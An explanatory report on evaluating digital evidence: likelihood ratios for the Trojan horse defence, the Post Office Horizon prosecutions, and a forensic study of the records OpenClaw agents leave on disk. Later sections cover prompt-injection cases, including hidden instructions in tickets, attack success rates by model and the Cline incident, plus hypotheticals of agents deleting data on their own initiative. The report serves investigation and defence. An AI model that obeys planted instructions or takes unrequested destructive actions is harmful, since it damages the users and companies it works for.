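Although the search history looks incriminating, it does not change the ratio, because a stranger would also have needed to search for the files. The innocent-looking payment raises the ratio 18-fold because it suggests that Mr X was at the computer. The network does not account for the dates of the searches, which were made before, on and after 8 September. A stranger who connected only once could not have made them all.

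### What the missing logs are worth

The absence of remote-access logs is the strongest of the five findings. If a stranger did it, the probability of finding no logs is:

P(no logs) = 1 − P(the stranger used LogMeIn) × P(its logs were created and survived)

Vink sets both probabilities on the right at 0.98, which gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.04. If Mr X did it, there would usually have been no remote session to log, so the probability of finding none is about 0.95. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a ratio of about 24.

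Nearly all of the total likelihood ratio of 1,428 depends on the assumption that using LogMeIn would have left logs that lasted five months. If only half of such logs survive that long, the probability of finding none after a stranger's visit rises to 0.51. The likelihood ratio for this finding falls from 24 to 1.9, and the total falls to 114. If such logs never survive that long, their absence has a ratio of 1 and the total is 60. The same problem arises if the stranger used a different remote-control program, since LogMeIn would not have logged the visit.

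The examiner can check how long LogMeIn keeps its logs. The lack of any for 8 September is meaningful if the disk still holds logs from August 2023, but means almost nothing if the oldest surviving log is from December. The examiner can also install the same version of LogMeIn on a test machine, connect to that machine, and see what the software records and when it deletes old entries.

Deliberate deletion is harder to deal with, because Vink assumes that whether a trace survives does not depend on who made it. That is reasonable for logs a program deletes on a schedule, but a stranger framing Mr X would have had a reason to remove the remote-access logs and leave the rest. As with Aaron Caffrey's self-erasing Trojan, the examiner has to look for signs of wiping or records elsewhere, such as any the remote-access company keeps on its own servers.

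### How much the result depends on judgment

Vink tests how the result changes with the computer's level of protection, which makes little difference. Changing some of the other inputs and recalculating makes much more:

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Vink's figures, protection unknown | 1,428 |
| Computer well protected | 1,477 |
| Computer poorly protected | 1,363 |
| Probability of 0.5 that remote-access logs survive | 114 |
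| Probability of 0.3 that Mr X was using the computer normally while a stranger downloaded the files | 238 |
| Both of the previous two changes | 19 |
| Probability of 0.05 that the stranger opened or changed the files | about 14,300 |

The payment's ratio of 18 comes entirely from the assumption that Mr X was rarely at the computer while a stranger was downloading files (0.05, against 0.90 if he did it himself). That may be fair if the stranger had to move the pointer on Mr X's screen, but it is much less so if the download ran invisibly in the background, since the stranger would then have had little reason to wait until Mr X was away. The last row shows that uncertainty can also work against Mr X. If people who plant files seldom open them, the viewing history is far stronger evidence that he downloaded them himself.

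Even this simplified case needs more than 30 probabilities, and many examiners feel overwhelmed by having to supply them. Vink replies that examiners already make such judgments unconsciously, so a network requires no more guesswork than current practice. It also lets others see and dispute the guesses. She argues that no case has a single correct likelihood ratio, network or probability, because each depends on what the expert knows and chooses to include.

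This is a good reply to anyone who prefers an unexplained expert opinion, but 1,428 is still not a measured quantity, and a court could easily mistake it for one. Vink accepts that forensic experts are best placed to estimate whether software creates a trace and how long the trace lasts, but she also accepts that they may not know how a stranger with remote access tends to behave. If the result is sensitive to such a probability, she suggests telling the court that the probability lies outside the expert's field, and perhaps asking a criminologist. By that standard, the examiner should not vouch for the payment's ratio of 18.

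Measured data would help but also have limits. Schramp and Gruber review thirteen works that use data to calculate likelihood ratios for digital traces such as sensor measurements. Another chapter of Vink's thesis does this for walking distances recorded by iPhones. In one test, the method gave a ratio of about a million in favour of the wrong distance. Vink then tried two ways of capping the ratios at what the data could support. With 182 to 292 test results per comparison, the caps ranged from 36 to 127. The figure for Mr X is more than ten times the highest cap and is not based on test data.

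The findings may also depend on one another. Vink gives a stranger an even chance of putting the files in the home directory, because a stranger who wanted police to find them would do so and one who wanted to stay unnoticed would not. The same motives could affect whether the stranger opened the files in VLC. Suppose half of strangers want to frame the owner and have a 90% chance of doing each act, while the other half have a 10% chance. Each act still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the probability of both is 0.41, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The likelihood ratio falls from 1,428 to about 870. An examiner can represent this dependence in a network by adding the stranger's motive and connecting it to both acts, which is a good reason to use a network instead of multiplying five numbers.

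### When the true explanation is not on the list

A likelihood ratio of 1,428 favours one proposition over another, but both could be false. For example, malware could have downloaded the files without anyone controlling the computer. It would leave no LogMeIn logs, and it could run while Mr X was paying a bill. The two findings that contribute most to the ratio would then do little to show whether he or the malware downloaded the files. The eMule searches, which don't affect the ratio when the alternative is a stranger, might become the best evidence against him, because malware would be less likely than a person to search for the files by name.

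Vink divides the alternative into three: someone else knowingly downloaded the files, an automated process did, or Mr X did so unknowingly. The examiner can compare each with the prosecution's proposition, or combine them by giving each a weight. The combined ratio can be misleading because it depends on the weights. Suppose the findings are 1,428 times as probable if Mr X knowingly downloaded the files as if someone else did, but only 10 times as probable as if he did so unknowingly. The combined ratio is about 20 if these two alternatives get equal weight, but about 94 if 90% of the weight goes to someone else having done it. The weights are prior probabilities, so reporting the separate ratios is clearer.

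This method can compare only explanations that somebody has thought of. *Considering 'technically possible' alternative meanings for data traces* recommends that examiners routinely ask what else a trace could mean. They can still miss the truth, as happened with a real intrusion that turned out to be the work of an AI laboratory's own agent. If the findings are improbable under every listed explanation, that is only a weak sign that one is missing. The findings about Mr X, for example, have a probability of only about 5% even if he is guilty, mainly because few people make a bank payment in any particular hour.

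Examiners can also go wrong by declaring an alternative impossible. The ISO 21043-4 standard allows a categorical conclusion if the examiner judges that the observations could not arise under any alternative proposition. *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) criticises this as overreach. If the observations have zero probability under every alternative, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and nothing found later could change the conclusion. The prosecution's expert at Caffrey's trial took a similarly categorical position on self-erasing Trojans.

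*Responding to the implausible, incredible and highly improbable stories defendants tell* (Jellema, 2019) discusses the Dutch Supreme Court's ruling in the Venray murder case. The court held that judges should normally cite evidence that refutes a defendant's explanation, but may also reject it without such evidence if they find that it did not become plausible. In Bayes' rule, refuting evidence changes the likelihood ratio, while an explanation can be implausible because its prior odds are low.

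### The European guideline and the C-Scale

In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published the guideline on evaluative reporting that Champod and colleagues explain to lawyers. It requires an expert's evaluation to be balanced (it considers at least two competing propositions), logical (it avoids the prosecutor's fallacy), robust (its conclusion can withstand questioning) and transparent (others can follow how the expert reached the conclusion).

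Vink's network does well on all of these except robustness. The guideline includes a scale for putting likelihood ratios into words, on which 1,428 is "strong" support, 114 is "moderately strong" and 19 is "moderate". Changing two debatable inputs can therefore lower the conclusion by two grades. Vink recommends using the network mainly to check one's own reasoning, keeping it in the case file and noting in the report that it exists. That is sensible for readers who would struggle with the full diagram, but the report should also give the range of results that Lund and Iyer ask for.

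Digital examiners have another kind of scale, the Certainty Scale or C-Scale, which Eoghan Casey, a specialist in digital evidence, proposed in 2002. Its seven grades run from C0, for evidence that contradicts known facts, to C6, for evidence that is tamper-proof and unquestionable. A single source that is not protected against tampering gets C2, "somewhat uncertain", but several such sources can reach C4, "probable", if they are independent and agree.

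The C-Scale grades how far an examiner can trust that something happened. In Mr X's case, a payment record found only on his computer might get C2, and matching records from the bank would raise the grade. But Mr X could have made the payment whether he or a stranger downloaded the files, so even a C6 grade would not measure how strongly the payment favours one explanation over the other. Vink's network can be used to compare the explanations, but only on the assumption that the traces on the disk are genuine. AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha combine the C-Scale with Bayesian reasoning in *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*.

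An investigation of the deleted orders table needs both kinds of assessment. The agent's unprotected transcript would get C2 by itself. The cloud provider's log would get a higher grade, but only as evidence that the deletion command arrived at 02:14, not as evidence of who or what sent it.

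## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions, where logs were read as proof against the user

For more than a decade, the British Post Office treated entries in its accounting system, Horizon, as enough to show that someone had taken money. It prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches, mostly for theft or false accounting, because Horizon showed that their branches should have held more cash than they did. Many of them said the figures were wrong, but this was hard to test because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled the computers that held the evidence.

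### How a shortfall became an accusation

Subpostmasters, self-employed people under contract to the Post Office, run most of its branches. From 1999, the Post Office gave them Horizon, a combined till and accounting system. Everyone who worked at a counter logged on with a personal user name and password. When one of them sold stamps or took a deposit, Horizon recorded the transaction with that person's user identity, the counter, the time and the amount. It used these entries to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted what was there:

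shortfall = cash and stock that Horizon calculated − cash and stock that the subpostmaster counted

A branch can have the same shortfall whether somebody stole from it, somebody typed a wrong amount, a software fault recorded a transaction twice, or somebody outside the branch changed its records.

The Post Office treated Horizon's figure as correct, and subpostmasters could not register a dispute on screen. Before a branch could move into the next period, the subpostmaster had to pay any shortfall or agree to owe it. Some who could not pay entered cash they did not have, which is false accounting, and prosecutors could present it as an attempt to hide a theft. But a subpostmaster had much the same reason to enter a false figure if a software fault had created the shortfall, so the false figure was weak evidence of theft.

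Complaints did not always lead anyone to examine the system. The Post Office had promised the MP of one subpostmistress, Mrs Stubbs, a full investigation. In comments included in the Post Office Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, a judge said that, on the evidence he had seen, the investigation consisted only of Fujitsu's assertion that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

### What the High Court found about the rival explanations

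A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in the High Court's sixth judgment in the case, *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019). He accepted that most of the 29 suspected faults the two sides' experts had examined were real. He called the version in use until 2010 "not remotely robust" and found a material risk that this version and its first replacement had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

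One fault is named after Dalmellington in Scotland, where it came to light in 2015. A user delivering £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch scanned the barcode on the sealed pouch, and Horizon recorded the delivery. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open because of an error in how Horizon had handled an earlier log-out. Each time the user pressed Enter, Horizon recorded the same pouch again. It recorded four deliveries of £8,000 in total, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

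All four entries carried a real user ID, a real counter and a plausible time. Someone who read only those fields would conclude that the user had accepted four pouches and lost three. A check of the barcodes would have exposed the error, because all four were the same and a pouch can arrive only once. So would a check with the depot that packed the cash, which had sent one pouch. Fujitsu later found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches, going back to 2010. The Post Office's expert replied that later corrections had fixed most of them, but until someone made the correction, the account showed a loss of money that had never existed.

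The Post Office had long denied that anyone outside a branch could change the branch's accounts. Richard Roll, a former member of Fujitsu's support team, gave evidence that support staff could. In the original Horizon, each counter computer kept a copy of the branch's transactions and exchanged it with the other counters and with Fujitsu's central servers. Support staff could add a transaction at a central server, which gave the entry a counter number too high for any real counter, so a reader who knew the numbering could spot it. But staff could also connect to a counter in the branch and add the transaction there. Horizon then recorded the transaction as coming from that counter, and the entry could carry the identity of whoever was logged on. Similarly, when an AI agent uses an engineer's access token, the log records the agent's action under the engineer's identity.

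Support staff generally made these changes to repair accounts, though a faulty repair could create a new discrepancy. A full record of their work would have helped distinguish their entries from the subpostmaster's. But until 2015, the logs of staff with the widest access to the later version of Horizon showed only when they had logged on and off, not what they had changed.

Honest error was the remaining explanation, and nobody disputed that counter staff made mistakes. The judge criticised Fujitsu for blaming staff too readily. In 2001, one branch complained of "phantom transactions", which appeared on the screen when nobody had entered them. Engineers who visited the branch said they had seen this too, but Fujitsu still closed the complaint as user error. The judge did not decide what had caused each claimant's shortfall. The trial was about the system as a whole, and the parties settled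 before a later trial could consider individual branches.

The Post Office also relied on Horizon's scale. The system handled an enormous number of transactions in thousands of branches, so a fault seemed an unlikely explanation for any one shortfall. But theft by subpostmasters is unusual too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month a fault creates a large shortfall in 1 branch in 10,000, and a subpostmaster steals a similar sum in 1 branch in 20,000. In a given month, 99.99% of branches would have no such fault, but a large shortfall would still be twice as likely to come from a fault as from theft.

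### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra ran the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey. When auditors arrived in January 2008, she told them that money was missing and that former employees had stolen it. They found a shortfall of about £74,600. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, for which she stood trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. By then her lawyers were arguing that Horizon might have caused the losses.

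The prosecution had little direct evidence that she had taken anything. The judge reminded the jury that they had heard no evidence of camera footage, unexplained spending or hidden cash. The case depended on the shortfall, her false figures and a Fujitsu engineer's testimony that the system worked.

Charles McLachlan, the defence expert, suggested several ways Horizon might have failed. A badly calibrated touchscreen could have registered the wrong item, confusing screens could have led staff into errors, and the system could have lost or duplicated transactions while passing them between computers. To test these ideas, he needed the branch's complete transaction logs, Fujitsu's list of known errors and its support tickets. The Post Office supplied transaction logs for little more than a year of the two and a half years covered by the charge, and McLachlan could not search Fujitsu's error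 records for himself.

The Fujitsu engineer did test one suggestion, a fault the defence had learned of at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. Counters there had stopped exchanging transactions properly and showed different balances. He testified that this fault left recognisable signs in the logs and that he had found none in those from West Byfleet. If he was right about the signs, this was good evidence against that fault for the months the logs covered, but it was almost no evidence about faults the defence had never heard of.

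McLachlan could therefore say only that Horizon might have failed, which the prosecution could dismiss as speculation. But his failure to find a fault was little evidence that there was none, because he could not search the records most likely to reveal one. In the civil case nine years later, the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, had access to thousands of Fujitsu's error entries and more than 200,000 support tickets, which let him document faults that McLachlan could only have guessed at.

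The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. She was pregnant at the time. Afterwards, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the result would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

### The appeals of 2021

Misra was among the 42 people whose convictions the Court of Appeal reviewed in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021). The court asked whether Horizon's data had been essential to each prosecution, with no independent evidence that the branch had really lost money. It found that it had been in 39 cases, including Misra's, and quashed those convictions. It upheld the other three because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to them.

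The 39 won their appeals because they could not have had a fair trial and because prosecuting them at all had been an affront to the conscience of the court. According to *Court of Appeal Overturns 39 Convictions*, by Cornerstone Barristers, the chambers that represented Misra, the judges held that the Post Office had a duty to investigate claims that Horizon was faulty. Instead, it had assumed that the defendants were guilty unless they could prove otherwise, which in effect reversed the burden of proof. In 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of further convictions by statute.

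The court's question about independent evidence applies differently to the invented case of the deleted orders table. In the Horizon prosecutions, the disputed system was often the only evidence that anything had gone missing. Anyone can confirm that the orders table is gone by looking at the database, but the company still needs independent evidence of who or what deleted it.

### The presumption that the computer was right

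English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change this presumption, explains how it came about. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a document produced by a computer as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document's accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the presumption replaced section 69 in 2000.

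A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The side relying on the evidence must then prove that it was. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to have the evidence needed for a rebuttal. McLachlan faced much the same problem in 2010.

The main argument for keeping the presumption is practical. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, accepted in February 2026 that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But courts now receive text messages, medical records and driving licence records every day, and she warned that the criminal courts could come to a standstill if the prosecution had to prove that every phone and database behind them was working. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing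 campaigner for the subpostmasters, replied in March with examples from a letter the minister had sent him. He said the courts had not ground to a halt in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, in Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols, or in India, which has a strict statutory process for authentication.

The Ministry of Justice proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting systems or fraud detection tools. This would exclude material that a device merely records, such as messages, photographs and reports of data extracted from phones. An AI agent's transcript would be hard to classify because it is one program's record of text and commands generated by another program, the model.

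The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament, courts could have admitted computer evidence under the amendment if nobody challenged it, if they thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were satisfied it was reliable. Most text messages and medical records would therefore not have needed a technical inquiry, which would have met much of the minister's objection. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in favour of the minister's plan to change the rules of criminal procedure.

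The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who took part in the debate. The drafts are narrower than the amendment. They are meant to promote compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one on business documents and one on computer output that depends on information from a person. Under those sections, a court could be satisfied that a user had entered the right amount and still not know whether the software had recorded it four times.

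The committee signed *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* in June, and most of the rules took effect on 5 October 2026. They contain nothing about computer evidence, so they left the presumption as it was.

Abolishing the presumption alone would not have given McLachlan the error records. In the March debate, as Parallel Parliament reports, Baroness Kidron asked how a person affected by a glitch could argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Changing the burden of proof would make the prosecution defend its system, but the defence would still need the logs and support records to challenge the prosecution's account. Outside investigators face the same difficulty when an AI company decides which of its records they may see.

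### When examiners know whom to suspect

Even with full access, investigators may read records differently if they already believe somebody is guilty. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, tested this with 53 digital examiners from eight countries. All analysed the same hard drive. Some received only the basic facts of the case, while others were also told that the suspect had confessed, that she had a motive, or that the police believed somebody had framed her.

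Examiners who had heard that the suspect might have been framed recorded the fewest traces, and those who had heard about a motive recorded the most. Bias in what examiners record is difficult to correct later, because a colleague can challenge a doubtful interpretation in a report but will not know about a trace that was left out. A likelihood ratio calculated from the report would also omit that trace.

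Sunde and Dror also found that examiners given the same background information had low consistency in what they observed, how they interpreted it and what they concluded, so a different examiner might have reached a different result from the same drive. With only about 13 people for each version of the background, the study is too small to measure each bias precisely.

A company investigating the deleted orders table could guard against both problems with little extra work. One examiner could list the relevant log entries from around 02:14 before hearing whether managers suspected the engineer or her agent. A second examiner could make another list without seeing the first. If an entry appeared on only one list, the examiners would have to settle whether it mattered before anyone used it to decide who or what had deleted the table.

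## What an agent leaves on disk, from the OpenClaw examination

Before examiners can list the log entries from around 02:14, they need to know where an agent keeps its records and how much each one can prove. Researchers have worked out much of this for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Its harness, the program around the model, runs continuously.

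### How the researchers isolated each trace

For *Foundations for Agentic AI Investigations from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian 13 Linux. They first read the program's source code to find where it might store data. Then they performed one action at a time, such as sending the assistant a voice message or having it start a helper agent, and saved a copy of the whole disk after each one. A script compared each copy with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. They filtered out unrelated background activity, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed.

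This method, differential analysis, ties each trace to a known cause. An examiner who finds the same trace in a real case knows one kind of action that produces it, though other actions might too. The study covered only files on disk, not working memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the files last in ordinary use.

### What each trace can show

Nearly all of OpenClaw's records were in one hidden folder inside the user's home folder. The session transcripts were the most detailed. Each entry includes its own identifier and that of the entry it follows, so an examiner can restore the order of events. A message from Telegram begins with the sender's name, the sender's numeric ID and the time. This is good evidence of which Telegram account sent the message, but not of who was using the account. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it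 from an index, so the contents survive and the new file name records the time of the deletion.

Separate runtime logs record when each tool call started and ended, under the same identifier as the transcript. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone tampered with the transcript. But examiners have to compare the two quickly, because OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old whenever it starts up. If the orders table disappeared on Monday, restarting the assistant on Thursday would delete Monday's log.

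A scheduled task leaves a job definition, which contains the instruction and timetable, and a run history, which gives the time and outcome of each run. A job can run in the main conversation or in its own session. According to OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, a later version removed those separate sessions after 24 hours by default but kept up to 2,000 lines of history for each job. A week after the event, an examiner might therefore be able to show that a job ran at 02:14 but not what the agent did during the run.

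The agent's memory consists mainly of plain text files: daily notes, a profile of the user and a longer file that OpenClaw inserts into the prompt. These files suggest what information the agent had when it acted, and a note from March can affect a command in June. The reason a note exists is harder to determine, because the user may have asked the assistant to remember something, or OpenClaw may have had the model write the note silently before condensing a long conversation. To recover an earlier version of a file, Gruber and Hilgert search the transcripts for tool calls that read or changed it. This method misses any change the user made in a text editor.

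OpenClaw also keeps old copies of its settings file, each with the time of its last change. The latest copy from before 02:14 shows roughly what the agent could do at that moment. If the settings blocked it from running commands, that would be strong evidence that it didn't run this one, but if they allowed commands, that would be only weak evidence that it did.

According to the study, OpenClaw can hold a risky command until someone approves it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the file behind this feature, which lists the commands the user always allows and records the last command that matched each entry and the time of the match. Because the list applies to the agent's commands and not to what a person types, a match at 02:14 would point to the agent, though the next match for that entry would overwrite the record. When a command needs fresh approval, OpenClaw includes the approval's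 identifier in its messages about the run, so an examiner can connect the two. A person may not have reviewed an approved command, however, because in one mode an automatic reviewer considers the request first, and in another OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval.

OpenClaw records helper agents, or subagents, in a separate register, but by default it clears each entry within 60 minutes of creating it. The main agent's transcript lasts longer and contains the tool call that started the helper, including the task. The helper's own transcript often survives too. An examiner needs both transcripts to tell whether a "user message" in the helper's transcript came from a person or from the main agent.

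### Five kinds of trace, and a comparison with AutoGen

Gruber and Hilgert sort these traces into five "planes" and compare them with those an earlier study recovered from AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which several agents work on a task by exchanging messages.

| Plane | What it covers | In OpenClaw | In AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition ("the brain") | How the model reached a decision | Reasoning entries, changes of model | Nothing usable |
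| Identity and configuration ("the DNA") | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings, personality files, credentials | Scripts defining the agents |
| Knowledge and recall ("the memory") | What the agent knew | Memory files, user profile | Conversation held only in working memory |
| Communication ("the ears and mouth") | Who exchanged messages with the agent | Messages, attachments, channel settings | Encrypted network traffic |
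| Actions and effects ("the hands") | What the agent did | Tool calls and results, scheduled runs, subagent records | Nothing usable |

The taxonomy works best as a checklist. An examiner who has found the tool calls but nothing under "knowledge" can see that the knowledge traces are still missing. The taxonomy does not rank traces by reliability. A single transcript also supplies evidence for several planes, so traces from different planes may agree only because they come from the same file.

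In *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (2024), Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues ran three tasks on a Windows 10 virtual machine, using two agents and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tasks were to write a program that counts prime numbers, a marketing email for car insurance, and an example of code that might crash. They recorded network traffic throughout, stopped each run after three messages between the agents, and immediately captured the disk and the working memory.

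The disk showed when someone had installed AutoGen. The network traffic showed connections to the model's provider, but encryption hid the contents. Walker and colleagues found the model's replies in working memory after only some tasks, even though they captured the memory immediately, which real investigators can seldom do. They could not establish whether a person or an agent had prompted the model. The script on the disk contained the person's opening message, but after that one of the agents, the "user proxy", replied in the person's place.

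Gruber and Hilgert take the two empty planes as evidence that examiners without a taxonomy can overlook whole classes of evidence. Their argument is only partly convincing. AutoGen's developers had retired its logging function, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not return separate reasoning, so an examiner with a better checklist would probably have found little more on the disk. OpenClaw was easier to examine mainly because its developers had chosen to save more.

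### From a message to a deleted file, and the same deletion on a schedule

Suppose the engineer uses OpenClaw, and a backup of the orders table disappears from her laptop one evening. In the format that Gruber and Hilgert documented, the records might look like this:

| Time | Where | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 21:40:05 | Transcript, user message | "The disk is nearly full. Clear out what we don't need," with her Telegram name and ID |
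| 21:40:12 | Transcript, reasoning | The old database backups take up the most space, so deleting them would solve the problem |
| 21:40:13 | Transcript, tool call | A command to delete the backup, under the identifier "call 17" |
| 21:40:13 | Runtime log | The start and end of call 17, with an identifier for the whole run |
| 21:40:13 | Laptop's file system | The backup is gone, and the folder's modification time has changed |
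| 21:40:14 | Transcript, tool result | Call 17 succeeded |

The operating system, not OpenClaw, records the folder's modification time, but that time would be the same if the engineer had typed the command herself at that second. The evidence for the agent is the matching identifiers in the transcript and the log, which would be very improbable if she had typed the command, unless somebody forged both records.

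The reasoning entry connects the command to the engineer's message. The model produced the entry before the command, which makes it better evidence than an explanation the agent gives when asked later. However, it doesn't fully explain why the model chose to delete the backup, and it doesn't show what the engineer knew. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final reply to the user, so she might have read "I've freed up 12 gigabytes" and never seen the command.

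If the backup instead disappears during a scheduled job at 02:14, the tool call, its result and the change on the disk look much the same. But the run begins with a trigger from the scheduler, and no user message comes just before it. Gruber and Hilgert suggest flagging such activity as possibly autonomous.

This is a reason to look further back for who or what created the job. If an April transcript contains her message "delete old backups every night", she instructed the deletion, even though she was asleep when it happened. If the agent set up the job by itself while fixing something else, the deletion was its own initiative. If no transcript shows the job being created, someone may have added it by hand, or the transcript may be gone.

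### Evidence for the four classes of action

Gruber and Hilgert's four classes of action, which range from directly instructed to indeterminate, depend on tracing the action back in this way. The evidence for each looks different:

- For a directly instructed action, the examiner needs a message from the user that asks for the action itself, followed by a matching tool call.
- For an action derived from an ambiguous instruction, the message asks for a result and the reasoning supplies the means. The request to clear the disk belongs here.
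- For an action the agent initiated, the records are complete enough to show that no user message called for it, and the reasoning points to something else, such as a memory note or the agent's own earlier plan.
- An action is indeterminate if the records are missing, contradictory or equally compatible with two of the other classes.

The third class requires the most care because it depends on the absence of a message. A user could have given the instruction in another session, through a channel the examiner has not checked, or by editing one of the files that OpenClaw adds to the prompt. Examiners may also disagree about where an instruction stops being ambiguous, much as the examiners in Sunde and Dror's study disagreed about a single hard drive.

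There is no separate class for planted text. If an agent deleted backups after reading a web page with a hidden instruction to do so, the transcript would contain the page as a tool result. The user did not ask for the deletion, but attributing it to the agent's initiative would leave out the person who wrote the instruction. The examiner should therefore read the tool results before the command as closely as the user's messages. Showing that the planted text caused the deletion takes a further test, such as replaying the run without it.

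### Records that people can edit, and records that go missing

The transcripts in the study were text files in the user's own folder. OpenClaw's documentation describes them as append-only, meaning that OpenClaw only adds to them, but anyone with access to the laptop can still change a line in an editor. The documentation also calls the index of sessions "safe to edit". These records belong at the lowest level of Nian and colleagues' four-level scale, which is no protection. Comparing the transcripts with the runtime logs will catch a careless forger, but someone who can edit the transcripts can usually edit the logs too.

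The transcript also lacks any reasoning that the model's provider withheld. The version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert examined did not save the full text it sent to the model either, so they could reconstruct that text only from memory files, settings and earlier tool calls.

OpenClaw has also changed since the study. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, transcripts are now stored in a database, and the software no longer reads the old text files, which may still be in their folder. An examiner who followed the study exactly might find a transcript that ends on the day of the upgrade and wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped working.

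OpenClaw's *Database layout* also describes how the database stores some entries in compressed form, which a simple search of the text column misses. A tool call could then appear in the log but not in the search results, a mismatch that Gruber and Hilgert treat as a sign of tampering. The new format partly fills one gap, because OpenClaw can now save the text it first sent to the model for a user's message, including anything that extensions added, though it discards this copy when it condenses the conversation.

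### When the same request leaves different traces

Examiners usually learn what a program records by running it on a test machine, as they could with LogMeIn in the case of Mr X. This method is less reliable with an agent. Gruber and Hilgert found that when asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of things for it to check periodically. Even when they held fixed everything they could control, they could not make it behave identically each time.

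The OpenClaw examination gives three reasons why traces vary between runs. The model's output involves random sampling, the memory and other material in the prompt differ slightly, and outside services do not always return the same reply. Settings files, stored credentials and the folder layout stayed the same across runs, while the reasoning, the choice of tools and the agent's notes varied.

This makes a missing trace weaker evidence. Suppose the engineer says she asked for a reminder, and the examiner finds no scheduled job. In 20 test runs of the same request, the agent creates a job 12 times and edits the file 8 times. The probability of finding no job is then about 0.4 if she made the request and close to 1 if she didn't, so the missing job favours "no request" by a factor of only about 2.5. Finding nothing in either place would be much stronger evidence that she didn't ask, provided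 nobody had deleted the entry.

Twenty runs also leave the rate uncertain. A true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81% is reasonably consistent with the agent creating the job in 12 of 20 runs, so the ratio for the missing job could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5. The test runs need to use the same version of OpenClaw, the same model and, as far as possible, the same memory files as on the night in question, because a different note in memory could change how often the agent creates a job.

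## Testing whether planted text caused an agent's action

Test runs can also help show what made an agent act. Suppose a company uses an agent to sort support tickets, and the agent emails the customer list to an outside address. Its transcript shows it had just read a ticket containing a hidden instruction to do so. The company says the ticket hijacked its agent, a claim that resembles the Trojan horse defence.

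Malware can erase itself, but planted text often survives in the transcript. It is harder to tell whether the text had any effect, because a model may read an instruction and ignore it, whereas a computer that runs a Trojan carries out its code. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied 192 test runs in which agents had encountered planted instructions. They chose 96 runs where the attack had worked and 96 where the agent had resisted.

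How often planted text works depends partly on the model. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models about long documents in which they had planted, three times, an instruction to give a wrong answer. Qwen-2-7B gave the wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5 and 38% for Claude Haiku 3.

A detail of the action can sometimes show that planted text caused it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, points out that an ordinary log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient came from the page. If the customer list went to an address that appears nowhere in the prompt except the ticket, the address almost certainly came from the ticket. A planted instruction to "delete old records" provides no such distinctive detail, because the agent might have chosen the same command without it.

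### The Cline incident, from the investigator's side

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up another agent, running Claude, to sort the problem reports ("issues") filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue. Its title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, and for about eight hours anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw.

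Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the release back to an issue from 28 January whose title contained a planted instruction. The issue had disappeared from GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from GH Archive, a separate public record of GitHub activity. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026) in *Clinejection*, had meanwhile noticed odd failures in Cline's automated builds. Together, the records show this sequence:

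| Record | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Cline's code repository | From 21 December, issue titles went into the prompt of an agent that could run commands |
| GH Archive | On 28 January, an account copied Cline's code at 03:39 UTC and filed the issue at 03:51. The issue closed about five minutes later, with its title changed to "user error" |
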